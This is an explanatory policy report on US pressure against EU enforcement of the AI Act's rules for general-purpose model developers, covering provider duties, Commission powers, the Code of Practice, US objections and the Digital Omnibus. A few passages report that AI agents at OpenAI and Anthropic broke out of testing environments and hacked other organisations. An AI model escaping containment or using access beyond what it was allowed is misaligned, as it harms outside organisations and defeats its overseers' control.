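# US Political Pressure on EU Enforcement of AI Rules Against American Developers

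## The EU rules for general-purpose AI models and who enforces them

The AI Act, a 2024 European Union law, regulates artificial intelligence across the EU's 27 member states. One chapter covers companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to investigate and fine these companies. Most of the leading developers are American. The US administration and many US companies object that European digital rules unfairly burden American business, and President Trump has threatened tariffs in response to some European enforcement. By early December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation under the new powers, though the press reported that it was preparing its first two, into OpenAI and Anthropic.

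The scope for US political pressure depends partly on what the law requires of companies and partly on who decides when to enforce it.

### What the providers of models must do

Under the legal definition, which the European Commission quotes in its questions and answers on the Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can perform many distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many other products. The Commission explains in its guidance for companies that a model becomes an "AI system" only once a developer adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT is a system in this sense, and the rules described here apply to the model underneath it.

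The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company is headquartered and whether or not it charges for the model, but a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

Article 53 sets out the duties of every provider, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives its current wording. A provider must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining.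 It must also publish a reasonably detailed summary of the content in its training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model belongs to the class that the Act regulates most strictly.

The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary arithmetic steps. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk on other criteria, regardless of how much computing power was used to train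 it.

Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the official text, adds four duties for these providers:

- They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay.
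- They must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, with adequate cybersecurity.

These risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to a Commission statement reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

These provisions are short, and a regulator could enforce them strictly or leniently and still claim to be following the text. Words like "adequate" and "state of the art" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them. The boundaries are also unclear. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development.

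### Two dates and four powers

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Article 113 of the Act, which appears in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, applied the chapter on general-purpose models from 2025 but delayed the article on fines. The Commission's investigative powers are in a different chapter, which took effect on the Act's general start date a year later. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, so a company's newest model may be open to enforcement while an earlier one is not.

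The Commission has four powers over providers.

- Requests for information (Article 91): the Commission can demand the documentation that a provider has to keep, and anything else it needs to judge compliance.
- Evaluations (Article 92): the AI Office can test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has is insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks. It can demand access to the model for this purpose, including to source code.
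- Orders (Article 93): the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, to mitigate a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The legal term is "request", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine.
- Fines (Article 101): for intentional or negligent breaches, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling covers failures to hand over information, as the summary in the European Commission's *Article 101* makes clear.

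For companies with turnover above €500 million, the percentage cap on fines applies instead of the fixed one. A company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The percentage is based on worldwide turnover, not just European sales, which increases the possible fine for American companies that earn most of their money outside Europe.

The European Commission's power to evaluate models can be intrusive. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), its procedural rules for evaluations and fines, access can extend to a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) and to everything the provider's own employees can reach. A provider does not need the Commission's approval to launch a general-purpose model in Europe. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* describes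 a power to evaluate models before their release in the region, but Article 92 contains no such step. The closest thing to a licensing requirement is an emergency power in the procedural rules, which lets the Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases on an initial finding of an infringement.

All four powers are optional, because the articles that grant them use the word "may". A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and national authorities can ask the Commission to step in, but none of them can make it open a case.

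The European Commission's guidance page for companies, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". These dialogues began in the year before the enforcement powers took effect. The Commission says they continue much as before, with formal powers held in reserve for cases that dialogue does not resolve. This is an ordinary way to run a new regime, and it may well get results faster than litigation. But it also means that a lack of public action is weak evidence of either private progress or forbearance, meaning a deliberate choice by the AI Office not to use a power it has.

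These rules did not change when the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed duties for some other kinds of AI but did not amend the articles on providers' duties (51 to 55), the Commission's investigative powers and orders (88 to 94) or fines (101).

### Whose office the AI Office is

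The AI Office is part of the European Commission and is not independent of it. Article 3 of the AI Act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to it in the Act as a reference to the Commission. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office, but remains free to organise itself as it sees fit. Officials in the AI Office hold the dialogues and run the evaluations under legal authority that belongs to the Commission as a whole.

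The Commission is led by 27 commissioners, one from each member state, under a president, currently Ursula von der Leyen. They are political appointees whose responsibilities extend far beyond AI and include trade. The Commission negotiates with other countries on behalf of the whole EU and prepares the EU's response when another government imposes tariffs. The same leaders are therefore accountable for both fines on American AI developers and trade talks with Washington.

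EU law sometimes separates these roles. In data protection, for example, national authorities do most of the enforcement, and the law requires them to act completely independently of governments. The AI Act also leaves much of the supervision of AI systems, as distinct from models, to national authorities, although the Digital Omnibus moved some of that work to the AI Office.

The organisation chart supports only limited conclusions. It shows that a trade concern can reach an enforcement decision from within the Commission, but only the record of actual cases can show whether such concerns have changed decisions. Von der Leyen signed the July 2026 procedural rules, for instance, but the president routinely signs such regulations, so her signature is not evidence of her interest in any particular case.

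### The Code of Practice

The duties are so general that providers need a way to know what will satisfy the Commission. The main guide so far is the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to models with systemic risk and sets out practices for managing those risks.

Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that the Code had 26 initial signatories. The European Commission's public list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, alongside European companies such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. The leading American developers have therefore not taken a common position against the European rules. Most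 have accepted the Commission's preferred method of complying, though this does not necessarily mean they support the law.

The first benefit of signing the Code is that Articles 53 and 55 let a provider rely on it to show that it meets its duties, until formal European technical standards exist. A provider that does not sign must use some other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies. Meta has to do this for all of its duties, and xAI for those that the safety chapter does not cover.

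Signing the Code gives a company less legal protection than complying with a European standard. A company that complies with a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities start by assuming that it is obeying the law, to the extent that the standard covers its duties. The Code brings no such presumption, and the preamble to the July 2026 amendments describes the legal effect of such codes as "limited". A signatory can still face an information request, an evaluation or a fine.

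*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. That was a year before the Commission could fine anyone, and no completed case has yet tested this. Signatories also meet regularly with the AI Office. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described a group led by the Office, with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its members, that first met in January 2026 to coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research. The Code is therefore voluntary in that no company breaks the law by refusing it, but refusing still has disadvantages, and the Commission has considerable influence over how serious they are.

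### The two older laws behind the quarrel

Most of the transatlantic argument over digital rules has concerned two laws that are not primarily about AI. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that restricts the ways the largest platform companies can use their position, such as favouring their own services over those of rivals. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online content and requires platforms to act against illegal material. The largest platforms and search engines must also assess and reduce the risks their services create for society.

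The Commission enforces the DMA and supervises the largest services under the DSA. It has investigated and fined American companies under both laws, but the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have no such record yet. Enforcement of the two older laws has also drawn reactions from Washington. The Next Web reports that in July 2026 the EU fined Google $1 billion under the DMA, and that Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. The Commission's new powers over AI models took effect within weeks of that exchange.

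## The objections of the US administration and American companies

American critics of the EU's AI rules make four main arguments: the rules slow innovation, they apply European law to products designed in America, their cost falls mainly on US companies, and their vague wording gives officials in Brussels too much discretion. Few critics press all four equally. Since early 2025, the US government has complained less about the AI Act than about the DMA, the DSA and some countries' taxes on digital services.

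### What US officials have said

| Date | Statement | Foreign measures that officials named |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris | The DSA and the EU's data protection law |
| February 2025 | White House memorandum on overseas fines | Digital services taxes in seven countries |
| April 2025 | Letter from the US Mission to the EU | The draft Code of Practice under the AI Act |
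| July 2025 | Remarks by Michael Kratsios, a White House official | The Code of Practice and the AI Act |
| March 2026 | Annual report on trade barriers | The AI Act, among many other laws |
| April 2026 | Remarks by Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative | The DMA |

Vance said at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that some foreign governments were reportedly considering "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". His examples were the DSA, which he criticised for policing opinion, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which he blamed for endless compliance costs at small firms. His examples did not include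 the AI Act, although its first provisions had taken effect nine days earlier.

Later that month, President Trump turned the complaint into trade policy by signing the White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025). In it, he promised tariffs and other responses whenever a foreign government imposes a fine, tax or other burden on American companies that is "discriminatory, disproportionate", or designed to transfer their money or intellectual property abroad. The memorandum does not mention the AI Act, the DMA or the DSA.

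Its criteria are broad enough to cover the AI Act anyway. Officials choosing a response must consider foreign regulations that could "inhibit the growth or intended operation" of US companies, and any practice that could require a company to jeopardise its intellectual property. A developer could plausibly claim that its intellectual property was at risk if the Commission demanded access to a model's weights. Trump also told the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which handles trade negotiations and investigations, to create a process for companies to report foreign rules that harm them disproportionately. AI developers could use this process to complain about EU rules.

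The first known US intervention aimed specifically at the AI rules came in April 2025, while independent experts were still drafting the Code of Practice. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that the letter had arrived.

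Accounts of the letter differ on how much the Americans wanted. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* describes a demand to withdraw the Code and attributes the phrase "excessively burdensome" to the letter. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) suggests the same, but the article describes an argument against adopting the Code "in its current form", as do Bertuzzi and Whitford. *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into application*, by the law firm DLA Piper, mentions suggestions to streamline the text and delete certain provisions. It seems more likely that the Americans wanted the Code changed than withdrawn, since a government that wanted no Code would have had little reason to propose edits.

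The administration's complaint changed after the Commission published the final Code in July 2025. Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said on 30 July that the EU was forcing leading American companies to sign to reach its large market. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'* that Kratsios attributed the signatures to last-minute tactics by a Commission whose AI Act was proving inadequate. A former EU policymaker strongly rebutted that assessment.

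Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that the Code is not legally binding, so the charge of force is legally wrong. The charge is more defensible if it refers to commercial pressure, since the regulator that offered signatories an easier way to comply would also decide later whether to fine them.

The AI Act next appeared in the National Trade Estimate, an annual catalogue of foreign trade barriers. USTR (2026) sent the latest edition to the president and Congress on 31 March 2026, after consulting other agencies, US embassies and the public. St. Louis (2026) writes in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* that USTR listed the AI Act as a trade barrier, as it had in 2025, and added AI policies from five other jurisdictions, including Japanese subsidies for domestic AI and procurement rules in Korea and Ecuador. St. Louis works for Public Citizen,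 a consumer group that opposes the Estimate's approach, and she accuses USTR of repeating the demands of large companies.

The Act does not seem to have been a priority in that report. USTR did not mention it in its announcement. Neither did CCIA (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for large technology companies, when it welcomed the report and highlighted the issues it cared about most, including digital services taxes, platform regulation and restrictions on cloud services. Being listed in the report carries no penalty by itself, though USTR uses the report to set its enforcement and negotiation priorities for the following year.

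Greer's own remarks two weeks later had the same emphasis. At the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, he attacked "laws like the Digital Markets Act" for treating size itself as an offence, according to the transcript in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026). At a congressional hearing on 16 April, Representative Ben Cline gave him a list of European measures Cline considered discriminatory. The list included the DMA, a space law and a separate Cloud and AI Development Act, but not the AI Act.

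Advocates outside government had similar priorities at the time. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that has documented more than 100 foreign digital policies it considers unfair, called for a broad trade investigation under Section 301, the US law that permits tariffs against unfair foreign practices. ITIF's *The Administration Is Using Section 301 to Fight Unfair Trade Practices* lists the DMA, the DSA, GDPR enforcement and digital taxes as European targets. By September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its powers over AI models, ITIF had published a critique devoted solely to the AI Act.

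Industry groups are also asking USTR to pay more attention to AI. *CCIA Submits List of Digital Trade Barriers for USTR’s Annual Report* (Jones, 2026) summarises the suggestions CCIA submitted in October 2026 for the next trade-barriers report. CCIA counted 778 barriers in 76 countries, up from 516 in 61 countries a year before. It highlighted "emerging challenges to AI development" and copyright laws that constrain how American companies train their models. The increase is a poor measure of how fast regulation is growing, since CCIA covered 15 more countries and added three categories, including one on satellites and submarine cables.

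### The four arguments

Vance made the fullest official case that regulation would harm innovation. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and said the open regulatory environment in the United States encouraged companies to experiment and invest. He said that forecasters expected the world to spend roughly $700 billion on AI in 2028, and that more than half would probably go to the United States. He also argued that restricting AI now would protect incumbents, because large companies can absorb legal costs that small ones cannot. Some companies had responded to the GDPR by blocking European users.

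One objection is that the EU's rules cause Europeans to get new AI tools later or not at all. Google made this case in July 2025 in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*. It estimated that prompt and widespread use of AI could add 8%, or €1.4 trillion a year, to the European economy by 2034, and warned that the AI Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI".

Neither number isolates the effect of regulation. America's lead in AI investment also reflects its capital markets and existing technology companies, and Google's estimate concerns the benefits of adopting AI, not the cost of the Act. Vance's argument about incumbents is hard to apply to the rules for general-purpose models, because the most demanding duties apply only to models that few companies can afford to train. Start-ups that build on those models also benefit from the information providers must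 give them. His argument fits the GDPR better, since that law also binds small firms.

The second argument is about who has the authority to regulate an American company. In the February 2025 memorandum, Trump accused foreign governments of exerting "extraterritorial authority" over US technology companies and called the measures he listed violations of American sovereignty. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (2025), made the same argument about digital taxes, saying that they fall on companies that are otherwise mostly not subject to foreign jurisdiction. At the April 2026 hearing, Greer said in an answer about Korea that he wanted Congress, rather than other countries, to set the rules for American technology companies, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog.

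This objection is stronger for AI models than for most exports. A carmaker can build a different version for Europe, but an AI developer typically trains one model, at great expense, and sells it everywhere. The AI Act's duties on documentation, risk assessment and cybersecurity therefore affect work done in laboratories and data centres in the United States. If the Commission ordered a change to a model, the developer might find it cheapest to make the change for all its customers, including Americans who have no vote in European elections.

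The usual reply is that a company accepts these duties by choosing to sell in Europe, as any importer does. That is convincing when a European customer uses the product, but less obviously so for the investigations that the Commission is reportedly preparing. These concern incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. The European interest is easy to see if they had. Otherwise, the Commission would be examining how American companies run their internal tests, mainly because those companies also sell models in Europe.

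The third argument is that American companies bear most of the cost. Nagrath (2026) makes it in the ITIF critique, *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*. American developers produced 40 notable foundation models in the year covered by Stanford University's 2025 survey of the field, while European developers produced three. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European. US chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese chatbots receive 0.03%. Nagrath concludes that the Act makes it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese rivals, which have little European business to regulate and can spend the savings on research or on expanding in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

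She also objects to basing fines on worldwide turnover, because revenue from unrelated businesses raises the maximum. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and its AI business was earning about $13 billion a year, less than 5% of that. The ceiling for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of turnover, or about $8.5 billion for Microsoft. This supports her point, since it is roughly two-thirds of what the AI business earned in a year. Nagrath gives the ceiling as 7%, which would be nearly $20 billion and well above Microsoft's AI revenue, but that ceiling applies to other breaches of the Act, chiefly the use of prohibited AI practices.

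Greer regards such disparities as evidence of discrimination. He said at the Hudson Institute that European ambassadors tell him their digital laws apply to everybody equally, "but only if they make above a certain amount globally" and have business models that resemble those of US companies. He was talking about the DMA, which applies only to companies above certain sizes. The AI Act's threshold depends on computing power, and European and Chinese developers whose models cross it have the same duties as American ones. Whether an unequal effect is enough to make a law unfair is also disputed, which matters for any trade case.

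The fourth argument is that the Act leaves officials too much discretion. Its duties are loosely worded, so a provider may learn what they require only when the Commission objects. Critics think the Code of Practice only shifted this discretion to the drafting stage, where officials and the experts they appointed filled in details that legislators had left open. Companies then had good reason to accept the result. Kratsios had this in mind when he treated the Code as a late fix for a defective law.

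Whether the reported investigations lead to fines could depend on how officials, and eventually judges, interpret the Act's research exemption, whose limits legislators left unclear. Both companies' incidents happened during testing. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers already disputed that the Act reaches that far when the Commission began its inquiries.

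Defenders of broad wording can answer that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write specific tests into law, and that the EU's courts can review any fine. Adding detail is the obvious way to fix the vagueness that the American side complains about, but when the Code's drafters did so, the US Mission reportedly called the result excessively burdensome and asked them to delete some of it. The two complaints are compatible only if Washington wants fewer duties, each precisely defined. No US official has published a version of the rules that would fit that description.

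The argument about discretion depends less on a developer's nationality than the other three do. Mistral, a French developer, has the same reason as OpenAI to want clear rules. The argument is also awkward for a government that is applying pressure, because officials with no discretion could not respond to pressure.

### Where the companies differ

American companies did not follow the administration's lead on the Code of Practice. The day after the Commission published it in July 2025, Meta, Google and OpenAI said they were still studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. CCIA's European branch, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had already criticised the Code's burden as disproportionate. Three weeks later, Amazon and Google had nevertheless signed it, and Meta had refused.

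Meta's stated objections were legal. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the voluntary Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. The objection about uncertainty is the same as the argument about discretion.

Some observers suspect a political motive for refusing to sign the Code. According to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Meta's decision had little to do with the Code's contents, because the company announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. The article also describes refusal as a way for US companies to signal support for their government and as a bargaining tactic to dilute the text. The timing is suggestive, but Meta could equally have been objecting to the drafts then in circulation. Its public position also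 changed at least once, since in July it told reporters that it had not yet decided.

xAI's explanation for signing only the safety and security chapter appears in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025): part of the Act and the Code promotes AI safety, but the rest is "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions are "clearly over-reach". This is a more precise position than the administration's. xAI did not object to Europeans regulating dangerous capabilities. It objected to the rules on copyright and transparency.

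Google signed the whole Code and criticised it in the same statement. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said the final version came closer than the first drafts to supporting Europe's economic goals, as Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* also notes. He said he hoped the Code, "as applied", would give Europeans access to good AI tools, which suggests that Google expected much to depend on enforcement.

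OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic also signed all three chapters. Anthropic gave the warmest endorsement, saying that the Code advanced the principles of transparency, safety and accountability, which the company had long supported. This endorsement is hard to reconcile with the claim that Europe was forcing companies to sign, but it is not conclusive, since a company has good reasons to be polite about a regulator that will soon be able to fine it.

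American companies differed in substance as well as tone. News From The States reported that some were ready to adopt the standards, while others denounced them as overreach. A company that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities can sign the safety chapter at modest extra cost, and may benefit if competitors have to do the same. Companies worried mainly about copyright litigation have different risks to weigh. It is therefore risky to treat the administration as speaking for an industry with a single interest, although all the large developers would presumably welcome lower fines.

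OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Code, have since been reported as the targets of the Commission's first investigations. Both have answered its requests for information, and the Commission says it is assessing their replies. The reported cases stem from particular security incidents, so signing may still bring some benefit. However, the cases suggest that any leniency for signatories has limits.

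### Washington since the summer of 2026

The American debate has moved towards regulation. In the summer of 2026, members of Congress began considering federal oversight of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and the White House was reportedly considering it too. This weakens the broadest version of the argument about innovation, because a government that wants its own developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, or report on them, cannot easily argue that any such duty would stifle the industry.

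The shift leaves room for narrower objections. Washington could accept the principle of testing while opposing the EU's rules on copyright and training data, as xAI did a year earlier. The argument about authority might become stronger if Congress passed a law. American developers would then answer to two regulators for the same risks, and Greer, who prefers regulation by Congress to regulation by foreign governments, could point to an American alternative. US officials could ask the Commission to accept American evaluations instead of its own. But if the two laws were similar, it would be harder to portray the European one as an attack on American companies.

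Washington continued to pursue other priorities after European enforcement began. On 14 August 2026, twelve days after the Commission gained its powers over AI models, the United States publicly pressed the EU to change its rules. According to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026), it wanted changes to legislation that makes large companies responsible for environmental and social harm in their supply chains. Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reported that the Americans also accused Brussels of enabling Chinese companies to evade US tariffs.

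The first news of the planned investigations also brought no obvious official US response. Stanciuc's article of 6 December quotes a Commission spokesperson and notes that neither company had immediately replied to Bloomberg, but it includes no comment from the US government. Two days of press coverage is too little to infer much from. Trump's tariff threat in July 2026 followed a completed decision, the DMA fine on Google, whereas the Commission has not yet taken even the first formal step against an AI developer.

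## European positions: enforce the law as written, or ease it

Europeans disagree about how to answer the American objections. The Commission says publicly that the EU adopted its digital rules democratically, applies them to every company in its market and will not trade them away. Many members of the European Parliament and civil society groups agree, and some want tougher enforcement than the Commission has carried out. Many European companies and some governments want lighter rules because they believe these would help Europe's economy, regardless of the US position.

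This disagreement makes American influence hard to measure. The EU softened parts of the AI Act in July 2026, as both the Trump administration and much of European industry had asked.

### The case for enforcing the law as written

In trade talks, the US administration offered the EU lower steel and aluminium tariffs if it eased its digital rules. In December 2025, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič defended the rules as "democratically adopted by us through a very thorough legislative process" and promised to protect Europe's "tech sovereignty", according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025).

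He had also rejected the charge of discrimination, telling the Americans in November 2025 that the rules were the same for every company in the single market, wherever it came from (Armangau, *EU must ‘stand by the promises made’ on digital rules*). The AI Act supports him, since Article 2 covers providers wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text). But neutral wording does not answer Greer's complaint, which is about the effect of European rules.

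Margrethe Vestager, a European commissioner until 2024 whom Trump nicknamed the "tax lady" for fining American technology companies, made the democratic argument more strongly. She told Euronews the same month that the EU had promised its citizens safe digital services and that a democracy must keep its promises. As a former official, she had no tariff talks to protect. She was defending the DMA and the DSA, but her argument applies to any law passed to protect the public, including the AI Act.

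Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped lead its negotiations on the AI Act, told Fortune (2025) that it would be "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration, because "it would never be enough". In *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*, Corlin and Tadeo noted in April 2026 that the EU had begun to emphasise cooperation over fines, but American tariffs on its steel were still 50%. This gives Benifei's argument only weak support, since the EU had not made the concession that Washington wanted, and a larger one might have worked.

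In that interview, Šefčovič ruled out only changes to the law. "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation, but we are ready to talk," he said, and he proposed a "digital dialogue" with Washington. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had not asked for the law's repeal. According to Armangau, Lutnick wanted the EU to apply its digital rules in a "more balanced" way. The Commission could give him some of what he wanted without changing the law, by opening fewer cases or taking longer over them. After the November talks, an unnamed European official came closer to ruling out that kind of concession, saying that negotiators should treat steel and digital policy as separate matters.

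Some supporters of the law worry more about timid enforcement than about repeal. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Benifei criticised the EU for learning from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His criticism is a little unfair to the Office, because OpenAI disclosed the breach in July 2026 and the Commission could not compel any company to answer questions until August. But the duty to report serious incidents had already applied for almost a year, and a regulator that relies on companies' public statements will miss whatever they choose not to publish.

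The AI Office has since done some of what Benifei wanted. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, announced that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the Office had judged the documents both companies volunteered to be insufficient. This fits the Office's stated preference for trying dialogue first. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* noted in June that the Office expected its dialogues with companies to intensify after August.

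The newsletter also summarises an article by Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, who argues that the Office's early choices will shape how seriously companies and other governments take the EU's approach. These choices include the order in which it uses its powers and how differently it treats signatories of the Code of Practice. If he is right, delays can weaken the EU's credibility even when each one is reasonable. But the advice to "enforce the law as written" leaves the timing open, because the law allows the Commission to act but doesn't specify when it should.

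### The case for lighter rules on European grounds

In July 2025, the heads of 46 European companies and associations asked von der Leyen for a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models, which took effect the next month, and on the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which were due a year after that (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). High-risk systems include those that perform safety functions in regulated products, such as medical devices, and those used in sensitive areas such as education and employment.

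The signatories included Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Philips, Siemens and Mistral. They argued that complex European regulation threatened the development of "European champions" and every industry's ability to use AI at the scale needed to compete globally, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). They also asked the Commission to put "regulatory quality over speed". More than 30 European AI start-ups sent a separate letter of complaint that week, China Daily reported.

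The argument for a delay is strongest for companies that use AI in products that already have to pass safety checks. An aircraft or machinery manufacturer that adds an AI component may face a second set of requirements for the same product. In 2025 it also had to prepare without the technical standards that would specify how to comply. Such a company can support the purpose of the law and still object to spending money on compliance before it knows what compliance involves. A company could also ask for a delay and still cooperate, as Mistral did when it signed the Code of Practice within weeks of asking for the pause.

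Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, had already made the most influential version of this case in a report that von der Leyen commissioned. He argued that Europe's productivity had fallen behind America's largely because Europe had missed out on digital technology, and that heavy and overlapping regulation, including rules on data and AI, made it harder for innovative European companies to grow. His diagnosis also covered investment, energy prices and fragmented capital markets. Draghi published the report in September 2024, two months before Trump won re-election, so he cannot have been responding to the second Trump administration. Governments made similar demands, and in June 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in the AI Act.

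American developers dominate the European market for general-purpose models, so pausing the duties on these models to help European competitiveness would have given most of the immediate relief to Mistral's largest competitors. Mistral might still have gained more relative to its size, since a small company has fewer people to do the paperwork. But during the pause, European companies that build on American models would have lost their right to information about how those models work and where they fail.

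Critics also think that American companies benefit from the wider campaign for simpler rules. Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, said in April 2025 that the Commission's "obsession" with simplification and competitiveness was inviting aggressive lobbying by large technology companies. Heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* notes that most lobbying against the Act had come from large American companies until the European executives joined in. The executives' complaint may be sincere, but their demands made them useful allies for American companies and gave the Commission a reason unrelated to Trump for easing the rules.

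### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. That text took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the rules on high-risk systems would have begun to apply.

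| Part of the AI Act | Original start date | Start date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
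| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The long delays therefore apply to high-risk systems, not to the rules that matter most to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

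The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. An official preamble is unlikely to mention foreign pressure even if there was some, but the second reason is easy to check. According to a European Parliament briefing, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their national contact points for supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Enforcing the high-risk rules in August would have been difficult even if every government had wanted to.

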